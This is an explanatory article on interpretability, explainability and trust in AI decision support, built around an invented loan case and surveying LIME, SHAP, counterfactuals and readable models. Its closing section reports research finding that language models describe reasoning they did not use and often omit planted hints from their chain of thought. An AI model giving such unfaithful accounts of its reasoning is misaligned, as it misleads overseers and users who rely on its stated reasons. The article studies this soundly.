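# Interpretable, Explainable and Trustworthy AI in Decision Support, and Whether Explanations Help the People Who Use It

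## What do interpretable, explainable and trustworthy mean?

A decision-support system gives a person a prediction or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, judges, loan officers and caseworkers use such systems. Many of the newer ones use machine learning, in which software derives a model, a formula that turns inputs into outputs, from records of past cases, rather than having people write the rules by hand. The person who receives the output has to judge how much weight to give it. To make that possible, governments, companies and researchers ask for systems that are interpretable, explainable and trustworthy, and researchers in the field of explainable AI (XAI) try to build them.

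These terms have no settled definitions. In *GFGE*, a framework for describing how explanations come about, Zhong (2026) finds that "interpretability" and "explainability" are still used inconsistently. Of the 15 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 treated the two as interchangeable. The other 8 insisted that they differ, but there is no agreement in the literature on how.

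### A loan officer and a score

In an invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan of €20,000. The loan officer enters her details, and the bank's system returns a single figure, a 31 percent risk that she will default (stop repaying). The average across applicants is 12 percent, and the bank advises its officers to refuse anyone above 25 percent. The officer may overrule the system, and may have reason to, because the applicant has mentioned a better job starting next month, which the form has no field for. This is AI-based decision support as Haag (2026) uses the term in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, because the AI predicts an outcome to inform human judgment. Under full automation, the system would refuse the loan without human review.

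If the officer cannot follow how the system arrives at 31 percent, the system is a black-box model. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Either can be true without the other. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. A bank that bought such a model without its weights would have a black box, even though the arithmetic is simple. A neural network with tens of millions of parameters is a black box even to engineers who can see every parameter.

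If a model is simple enough, a person can find the reasons for an output by examining the model itself. For other models, developers add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. For example, the method may change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model they cover. A global explanation describes the model's general behavior, such as that late payments raise the risk score and long employment lowers it. A local explanation accounts for a single output. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, give the example of explaining why a particular loan application failed. They suggest that a person looking for bias may need a global explanation, and a person who must justify one decision a local one. Generalizing from a local explanation is risky. *Explaining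 Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available methods produce, at best, "locally reliable but globally misleading explanations". An officer who learns that late payments mattered most for one applicant cannot safely conclude that they matter most for everybody.

Decision support mostly uses a handful of explanation types, which Haag sorts by the question each one answers. A feature attribution states how much each input contributed to the output. For the applicant, it might start from the average of 12 percent, add 11 points for three late payments and 9 for debts close to her credit limits, and subtract 1 for long employment, for a total of 31 percent. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. If she had made one late payment instead of three, her score would have been 22 percent, which is under the bank's limit. An example-based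 explanation compares her with similar cases, such as the ten past borrowers whose records most resemble hers, four of whom defaulted.

An officer who has one of these explanations cannot work out the others from it. The applicant cannot tell from the attribution how far her debts would have to fall, or from the counterfactual how much they counted against her. All of these explanations describe the model, and they may not also describe the world. In Lipton's example from credit scoring, borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending exactly as before. A counterfactual explanation based on this change would be correct about the score, but making the change would leave the applicant no better able to repay.

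### Definitions that conflict

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their definition of interpretability on a dictionary entry. A system is interpretable if it can explain its workings or put them "in understandable terms to a human". This very broad definition covers both a scorecard that the officer can read and add up and a neural network that comes with a clear commentary. They seem to want this breadth, since they propose a scheme of tests for explanation quality and hope such tests will work the same way whether the explanation is the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. They concede that nobody has a formal definition of explanation. Their definition also doesn't mention accuracy. One could reply that a false account explains nothing, but that makes accuracy an unstated part of what "explain" means.

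Lipton had argued a year earlier that no single definition would do, because people use the word for several different things. His main division runs between transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else one can learn from it. Transparency then splits again, according to what exactly a person understands:

- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the applicant's data and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation. A scorecard with six questions passes. A decision tree with thousands of branches does not, even though following one applicant down it might take a minute, and for that reason Lipton suggests that size and computing time may need separate standards.
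- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a branch of a tree reads "more than two late payments". A model whose inputs are themselves elaborate statistical composites fails here, however short it is.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a unique solution. For modern deep networks they have no such guarantee.

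A model can pass one of these tests and still be easy to misread. The weights of a linear model seem to describe the world directly, but they can change with the choice of inputs. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. He concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks. A linear model loses simulatability when it has hundreds of inputs, and decomposability when its inputs are heavily engineered. A compact neural network may be easier to understand than an unwieldy list of rules.

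Lipton counts verbal justifications, pictures of what a network has learned, local approximations and comparisons with similar cases as post-hoc explanations. He considers this the only kind of interpretability that humans offer. A loan officer who explains a refusal doesn't describe how their brain reached it, and the process that produced the explanation may have little to do with the one that produced the decision. Lipton uses this comparison both to defend post-hoc explanations and to warn about them. His example is college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often hidden racial or gender discrimination. He thinks developers could train software, on purpose or by accident, to give similarly misleading explanations.

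Researchers still use Lipton's terms, but the meanings have changed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, arranges the kinds of transparency as levels, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This does not follow from Lipton's definitions, because a person could work through a network of five neurons by hand without any theorem about where its training would end up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies algorithmic transparency to the path from input to output instead of to training. It still calls interpretability an "ill-defined concept".

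What Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording leaves out, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations*, put at the center. They judge an explanation on two counts. It is interpretable if its audience can understand it, and it is complete to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately, so that a person can anticipate what the system will do in more situations. (This completeness is a property of explanations. It has nothing to do with "incompleteness", Doshi-Velez and Kim's term for a gap between what people want from a system and what someone has written down as its objective.)

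The more complete an explanation is, the harder it tends to be to understand. ResNet, a popular image classification network, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about ten billion operations to classify one image. A printout of all of them would be a complete explanation, but no one could use it. "The system looks mainly at late payments" is easy to understand, but predictions based on it will be wrong for many applicants. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess an explanation method across the whole range between these extremes, rather than at one convenient point. They call a model "explainable" only if it is interpretable and can also answer relevant questions and withstand an audit, which interpretable models often cannot do. They also consider it fundamentally unethical to offer people a simplified description to increase their trust if they cannot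 understand the description's limits.

Completeness in this sense overlaps with faithfulness, the more common term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. The two differ, though, because an attribution might be entirely faithful to how the model scored the woman with three late payments and still be no use for predicting the next person's score.

Rudin uses "interpretable" more narrowly than any of these writers and applies it to the model alone. An interpretable model, on her definition, has a form that its builders have restricted so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. A bank might insist, for example, that an additional late payment can never lower the risk score. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimization problem. From some class of models, choose the model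 *f* that minimizes

(1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *zᵢ*) + *C* × InterpretabilityPenalty(*f*),

subject to whatever hard constraints on interpretability the domain calls for. Here the *zᵢ* are the *n* past cases, the loss measures how badly *f* does on each of them, and the penalty grows as *f* becomes harder to read. For a scorecard, the penalty could simply be the number of questions. The constant *C* sets how much accuracy the bank would give up, if it came to that, for a shorter card. Nothing in the formula fixes what the penalty is, because Rudin and colleagues think that readability differs from one domain to the next. Using few inputs usually helps with tables of data. A classifier of photographs that looked at only a few pixels would strike nobody as interpretable.

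Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the black box. It cannot be perfectly faithful, since a perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. It can also reproduce the original's outputs but get the reasons wrong. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not explicitly using race. Both inputs correlate with race in the data, so an imitation that does use race could match the predictions fairly well. The resulting explanation, that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black, would be false. Partly for this reason, Rudin concludes that builders of high-stakes systems should choose models that people can read.

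These definitions would lead to very different conclusions if the bank used a black box with a chart of feature attributions that the officer easily understood. Doshi-Velez and Kim would call the system interpretable. Lipton would say that it has a post-hoc explanation but lacks at least simulatability. Gilpin and colleagues would call the chart interpretable, but would not use "explainable" until someone had shown that the chart also describes the system accurately. Rudin would not call the model interpretable.

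Part of the disagreement is about terminology, and some sources use the same terms in nearly opposite ways. *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper for organizations that want to adopt such systems, follows a common convention in which interpretability concerns how a model works internally and explainability concerns why it made a particular decision. Broniatowski (2021) nearly reverses these meanings in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic.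 In the loan case, the attribution chart would be an explanation, and "lend to her only with a guarantor" would be closer to an interpretation. A bank that ordered an "interpretable" system under one convention could receive something quite different from a vendor who used the other.

Other parts of the disagreement are substantive, including whether people must be able to understand the model itself or only an account that accompanies it, and whether an account they understand is worth anything if it misdescribes the model. Zhong proposes treating explanation as an act of communication that can fail. An analyst makes sense of the system and passes on an account, which the recipient may interpret differently. This approach usefully treats the officer's understanding as something to test, but, as Zhong acknowledges, it does not by itself guarantee that the account is true.

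It is least confusing to use a separate word for each idea. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Explainability is a system's ability to provide accounts of its outputs that its audience can understand, whether or not anyone can understand the model itself. Whether such an account is faithful to the model is a separate question.

### Trust and trustworthiness

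Trust is a person's attitude of confidence in someone or something, and trustworthiness consists of the properties of the trusted party that would justify that confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for relations between people. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply it to AI and describe the two as "entirely disentangled". People can trust a system that does not deserve it or fail to trust one that does.

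Much writing on explainable AI blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, and often presents "trust" as a benefit of explanations without further comment. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that trusted systems have the confidence of their users, which is a fact about the users. Lipton questioned early on what "trust" meant. If it is only confidence that a model will perform well, a record of accuracy should be enough to establish it, and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust could also mean feeling at ease with a model one understands, but that may have no bearing on whether the model works.

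Jacovi and Miller describe trust as an expectation that a system will keep a particular "contract", meaning any stated expectation about its behavior. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust also requires the person to perceive a risk. In their example, a loan officer faces the risk that a wrong score leads to a default, and if the officer saw no such risk, there would be no question of trust. On this account, calling a system "trustworthy" is incomplete without specifying the contract. The bank's system could be trustworthy for ranking applicants by risk but untrustworthy for treating men and women alike.

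Jacovi and Miller distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust by its cause. Trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness produces it. To test this, they propose measuring how much people trust the system, secretly making the system better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If their trust does not change, it came from something else, such as an attractive interface. Jacovi and Miller cite work by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

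Warranted trust has two possible sources in this scheme, the system's reasoning and its observed behavior. Trust based on the reasoning is called intrinsic. The officer must understand how the system actually reaches its scores and find that this agrees with what the officer already considers sound reasoning about borrowers. A trainee with no idea of what sound lending looks like therefore gains no intrinsic trust from even the simplest scorecard. Extrinsic trust is based on observed behavior, as when a patient trusts a doctor for a long record of correct diagnoses without following any of them. This kind of trust depends on what the tests cover, and a model's success at predicting defaults on loans from a boom is little evidence of how it will do in a recession.

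So an explanation can succeed by making people trust a system less. Jacovi and Miller list distrust of an untrustworthy system among the proper aims of explainable AI. Rudin and colleagues make a similar point about readable models, which they say "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". A survey in which users report more trust after seeing explanations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the system deserved more trust.

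Reliance also differs from trust. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else, though they disagree about what. A broken alarm clock disappoints the person who relied on it, but doesn't betray them as a friend who breaks a promise does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers would accept talk of trust in robots only if it shares important features with trust between people, so people may not be able to trust a scoring system in the full sense. For decision support, the difference between what people feel and what they do matters more. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) defines trust as a "decision or disposition to rely", which merges the two. But an officer might have no confidence in a score and still follow it every time because overruling it means paperwork. The word "reliance" is best used to mean following a system's advice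 in practice, whether or not the person says they trust it.

Researchers differ on what has to be trustworthy. Jacovi and Miller assess the model. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, describes a shift from this view to one in which trustworthiness also depends on institutions. It matters to the loan applicant who checks the system for errors and whether anyone will hear an appeal, and inspecting the model would not show either.

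Official lists are similarly broad. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the agency is now revising, names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. One is "explainable and interpretable", and others include validity and reliability, safety, and fairness with harmful bias managed. The European Commission's guidelines also have seven requirements and include explainability under transparency. A system could therefore be fully explainable and still fall short on the other six items of either list.

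### Three systems for the same bank

The loan case shows the goals coming apart. Suppose the bank is choosing among three products, all invented.

The first is a printed scorecard with six questions, and the officer can add up the points in a minute. But it predicts default only slightly better than chance, and it deducts points for living in certain neighborhoods, regardless of the applicant's own record.

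The second is a neural network that gives a paragraph of reasons with each score. To produce the paragraphs, the vendor trained another model on letters by experienced loan officers. Lipton describes a similar technique and cautions that its explanations may be plausible without being faithful. The applicant's paragraph cites her debts, but the time of day she submitted the form affected her score most.

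The third is a neural network that returns only a number. The bank's statisticians have tested it on a large set of recent loans not used in its training, and checked its error rates separately for the groups of applicants they were worried about. It did well on all of these tests, which they repeat every quarter.

| System | Interpretable? | Explainable? | Trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable scorecard, inaccurate and unfair | Meets the goal: the officer can follow every step | Meets it: the points are the explanation, and a faithful one | Fails: the predictions are poor and some neighborhoods pay an unfair penalty |
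| Black box with a fluent but unfaithful explanation | Fails: no one can follow the model | Meets it in form only: people understand the account, but it is false | Fails: officer and applicant act on reasons that are not the real ones |
| Well-tested black box with no explanation | Fails: no one can follow the model | Fails: the officer has no account to give | Meets it for accuracy and fairness as tested; fails for any promise to give reasons |

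The scorecard is a poor product, but its faults are easy to see. An officer who reads it will notice the neighborhood penalty and can refuse to apply it, and Jacovi and Miller would call the resulting distrust warranted. The officer has no such chance with the network that produces courteous paragraphs. Its explanation would satisfy Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition on a literal reading, since it presents the output in terms that a person understands, but it would fail Gilpin and colleagues' requirement of completeness. Of the three systems, this one is probably the most likely to win an officer's confidence, and its faults are probably the hardest for the officer to detect. If the applicant believes the explanation, she may spend a year paying down debts that had little to do with her refusal.

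People will probably disagree most about the silent network. It lacks one of the seven characteristics on NIST's list. In Jacovi and Miller's account, it has earned extrinsic trust for what the tests covered, and a bank that wanted only good predictions might reasonably ask for nothing more. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because long study and use have validated the system. Lending fits these exceptions less well, and they give a "fair" classifier for loan approval as an example where people's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode completely. The tests covered only the groups that the statisticians thought of. The officer also can't tell how far the applicant's new job should lower the 31 percent without some account of what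 went into it.

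## Is a model people can read better than an explanation of one they cannot?

The bank with the accurate but unexplained network can give its officers reasons by replacing the network with a model that people can read, or by keeping the network and adding a post-hoc explanation. The better choice depends on how much accuracy the bank would lose by switching to a readable model, and on how far an officer can rely on an explanation of the network.

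### How readable models work

Rudin prints a five-line scorecard that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A person gets a point for having two or more earlier arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9 percent, 1 means 50 percent and 2 means 73.1 percent. Doctors have written such cards by hand for decades, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced this one. RiskSLIM searches for whole-number points between −10 and 10 that minimize prediction error, with a fixed penalty for each line. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression is much easier but tends to give less accurate cards.

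A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the list, penalizes each rule as well as each error. If the penalty per rule is 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point.

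An additive model has more freedom. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the heights:

score = *β₀* + *f₁*(*x₁*) + *f₂*(*x₂*) + … + *fₚ*(*xₚ*)

A fixed formula then turns the score into a probability. In logistic regression, every *f* is a straight line. In a generalized additive model, it can curve, so a borrower's second late payment could add a lot of risk and the sixth almost none. Each input has its own graph, from which the officer can read how much that input added for this applicant. Some versions add terms for pairs of inputs, such as income and loan size, which a colored grid can display.

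### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for readable models comes from a hospital project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, and guessing scores 0.5.)

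The project also tried a method that learns readable rules. It was less accurate, but one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld from these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

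The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to repair it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but they dropped the networks because they could not tell what else needed repair. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could fix that model by changing one weight.

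Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The old networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model lost very little accuracy. Its graphs again showed a lower risk for asthma, and also for chest pain and chronic lung disease, probably for similar reasons. An expert can delete or redraw such a graph. But deleting the asthma graph treats asthma as harmless, and redrawing it takes medical knowledge, because the records can hardly show how dangerous asthma is without intensive care if nearly every patient with asthma received that care.

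Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the pattern holds for them too. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers, who want to predict outcomes under normal care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

The rule stood out because the researchers knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They might have missed a harmful pattern that looked plausible. A post-hoc summary of the network might also have exposed the asthma problem. Rudin grants this about a similar case, in which a network that read chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which marked the type of machine. The pneumonia case is therefore better evidence for examining what a model has learned than for any one method of examining it.

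### How post-hoc methods work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, builds a small readable model that imitates the black box near a single case. For the loan applicant it would work as follows:

1. Make many copies of her record, each with a few details changed.
2. Run the black box on every copy and note the risk score.
3. Give each copy a weight, higher the more it resembles her real record.
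4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the weighted results.

The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. LIME picks the simple model *g* that minimizes Σ *π*(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the black box, the *z* are the altered copies, *π* is the weight and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The copies are random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this and other sources of uncertainty. Someone also has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, because it can't be determined from the data.

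Shapley attribution comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to models under the name SHAP, with the inputs as players and the prediction as the payout. Suppose a simpler loan system has just two inputs, income and missed payments, and gives these risks for an applicant:

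| What the system knows about her | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Income only | 30% |
| Missed payments only | 40% |
| Both | 60% |

Learning her income raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first and by 20 if the system already knows about the missed payments. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

- Income: ½[(30 − 20) + (60 − 40)] = 15 points
- Missed payments: ½[(40 − 20) + (60 − 30)] = 25 points

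Together they make up the 40 points between the starting risk of 20 percent and her score of 60. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) points out that Shapley values always add up in this way, while LIME's coefficients need not. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution in a broad class of additive explanations has this property and two other desirable ones.

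With 20 inputs the table would have more than a million rows, so software estimates the values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the original shortcuts assume that the inputs are independent of each other and that the model is linear. Most models also need a value for every input, so they can't score the applicant from her income alone. The software substitutes other applicants' payment records for hers and averages the resulting scores. It could use records from all applicants or only from those with similar incomes, and the two choices can give different attributions.

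The officer could easily read too much into the 15 and the 25, because they don't show how the inputs work together. Here income alone raises the risk by 10 points and missed payments alone by 20, but together they raise it by 40, and the method splits the extra 10 evenly between them. A model with risks of 20, 35, 45 and 60 percent, where the inputs don't interact, would get the same attribution.

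They also don't show what the applicant should change. The 25 points compare her score with the scores when her payment record is unknown, and the table doesn't give the risk for someone with her income and no missed payments. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for moderately rich models, methods like SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including what a person would have to change to get a different result. This is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still be informative about many actual models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than an attribution.

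These explanations are least able to show what causes default. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a credit model on 32,581 loan applications, and SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth among the model's 17 inputs. The lender's loan grade already reflects previous defaults, so the model captured their effect through the grade. Telling an applicant that her old default hardly counted would describe the model accurately but mislead her about the decision.

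Counterfactual search directly answers the question of what would have to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand, contest and alter decisions. Among the records that score below the bank's limit, the software looks for the record *x′* that is closest to the applicant's record *x*. It only needs to run the model, and anyone else who can run the model can check the answer. Defining "closest" is harder, because someone has to decide whether €2,000 less debt is a bigger change than one fewer late payment. As Rudin notes, the smallest change may also differ from person to person. For example, another applicant might find it easier to borrow less.

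### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues, as part of her case for readable models, that no explanation of a black box can be perfectly faithful to it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong for one applicant in ten, and the officer cannot tell which one. Rudin concludes that the officer can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

This objection works best against methods that imitate the model, as LIME does. A counterfactual involves no imitation and is exactly right about the one altered record it describes. Shapley values, if the software computes them in full, are correct averages of what the model does, but people draw conclusions from them that they don't support. Rudin's separate objection that explanations often leave out too much covers this problem. In one example, maps meant to show which parts of an image a classifier used are nearly the same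 for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

Rudin also points to practical problems with models people cannot read. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype one percent of them, most forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and judges may not know that they have to allow for this themselves. With a readable model, they could see that this factor was missing.

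The other part of the argument is that readable models are often as accurate as black boxes, or nearly so, at least on tables of meaningful data such as loan files. The short rule list above has error rates similar to those of COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. In 2018, FICO sponsored a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did just as well on the data, and a team that submitted one won a prize. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, changing the algorithm affected performance by at most one percent, while reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data.

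Other results are less favorable to readable models. In Pratama and Tseng's credit study, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.866, and their best combination of black boxes reached 0.954. On 6,517 test applications, logistic regression wrongly flagged 570 people who repaid and missed 473 defaults, while the combination wrongly flagged 40 and missed 364. These differences would matter to a bank. But logistic regression was the only readable model they tried, and an additive model with curves and pair terms might have closed much of the gap. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends on many inputs in combination.

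It is hard to know in advance which readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train. The comparison did not include black boxes, so it does not show how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable model. A bank would have to measure that on its own data. One of Rudin's proposals would require any company that introduces a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives were. A stricter version would ban the black box wherever a readable model did equally well.

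### Where readable models run into trouble

The case for readable models is weakest for images and text. For images, where using fewer inputs doesn't help, Rudin proposes building readability into the network. One design classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head, throat and feathers of a clay-colored sparrow, with parts of training photographs. It adds up the similarities to make its prediction, so the explanation is the actual calculation. These networks have been about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The viewer still has to trust that the network treats two patches as similar for the same reason a birdwatcher would. For text, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes language models whose builders fix in advance which concepts the model has and how it assigns credit to them.

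Secrecy can also keep people from reading a model. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it. The owner has little reason to, because nobody would pay for a rule they could apply for free. Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. Without such a policy, an outsider who can run a secret model but not look inside it can explain it only with post-hoc methods.

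Some interpretable models are also too large for a person to read through. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model has 56 graphs, and they concede that fitting 28 of them on one page made it harder to understand. They would rather give doctors a scrolling list, sorted by importance. As Rudin points out, a long set of rules can still give a short reason for a single refusal. But that doesn't help someone looking for another rule like the asthma one. A later section covers experiments on whether people make better decisions with readable models.

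### Many good models, many explanations

Rudin has a theory about why accurate readable models should exist. For most datasets, many models have an error within a small margin of the best model's. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the size of the set to noise. For example, nobody can predict exactly who will lose a job next year, so a complicated model of loan default has little advantage over a simple one. The paper cautions that problems with little noise may not have such large sets. Recognizing a dog in a clear photograph is presumably one of these problems, which would be consistent with the better record of black boxes on images.

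But if many models are equally good, an explanation of one may not hold for the others. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models that gave the same predictions across 24 datasets. In 35.4 percent of comparisons, the models' SHAP rankings of feature importance had a correlation below 0.5. The disagreement was greatest between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. Two models could therefore refuse the same loan applicant, with explanations that give her debts as the main reason for one refusal and her income for the other.

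Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that a ranking of a model's inputs by importance cannot always be faithful to the model, complete and stable. A complete ranking orders every pair of inputs, and a stable one stays the same when someone retrains the model. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated among borrowers. Some equally good models rely more on income and others more on the ratio. A faithful and complete ranking must put income first for some models and the ratio first for others, so it cannot be stable. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68 percent showed this kind of instability. They recommend averaging over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps changing.

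An explanation should arguably change when the model does. If the bank uses one particular model, a faithful ranking for that model is correct, even if another training run would have produced a different one. That ranking is useful to an officer who wants to know how the score came about, but the applicant will probably take it as a fact about herself rather than about the model.

Readable models have the same problem. Caraker and colleagues show that lasso regression, a method for building short linear models, is an extreme case because it can give all the weight to one of two correlated inputs and none to the other. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that equally accurate additive models can have visibly different curves. Experts can read several candidate models and choose one that makes sense to them, which Rudin counts as a benefit, but they may choose the one that confirms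 what they already believe.

Explanation methods can disagree about a single model too. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), an earlier comparison of six methods found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. In Pratama and Tseng's study, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but not on their order. LIME put owning a home first, and SHAP put it eleventh. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that nobody should expect many such methods to agree, because they calculate different quantities. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that correlated inputs are enough to produce disagreement, even in a model where the inputs don't interact. The disagreement between SHAP and LIME therefore does not prove that either is unfaithful. But an officer who sees one bar chart labeled "reasons for this score" cannot tell which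 quantity it shows.

### When a language model gives the reasons

Some systems now use a language model to write the explanation. In the simplest systems, another model makes the prediction, SHAP or a similar method produces the attributions, and the language model only turns them into sentences. Pratama and Tseng built such a system and closely checked one of its explanations, for an applicant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount. The size of the loan was by far the biggest factor in the high risk score, but the text never mentioned it. Instead, the text attributed the score to the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, all of which had lowered it. One case with a small model (2.7 billion parameters) can't establish how often such errors occur, but it shows that they can occur even when the instructions are clear and the data are correct. Pratama and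 Tseng recommend using software to check that every text names the biggest factor, cites only the factors supplied and correctly states whether each one raised or lowered the score.

That check is possible because the text can be compared with attributions. When a language model both gives the advice and writes the reasons, there is no separate record of how it reached the advice. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reasoning a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, is often not such a record, even though it looks like one. The paper calls a chain of thought faithful only if its steps matter to the answer, the answer depends on them, they include every important cause, and the reasoning is sound.

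Researchers traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, and found that it partly relied on something like a memorized table of rough sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another kind of test, researchers add an answer to the question as a hint and check whether the model's response mentions using it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

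Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving something out is different from being unfaithful, since any short text about a huge calculation has to omit most of it. When they allowed the models more attempts and more text, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the text never mentions it. These are good reasons not to treat the 25 and 39 percent as rates of false explanation. But an omission may matter as much to a loan officer as a falsehood would, because the officer cannot discount a remark in the file that swayed the advice if the rationale does not mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without planted hints, including,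 though less often, in models trained to reason at length.

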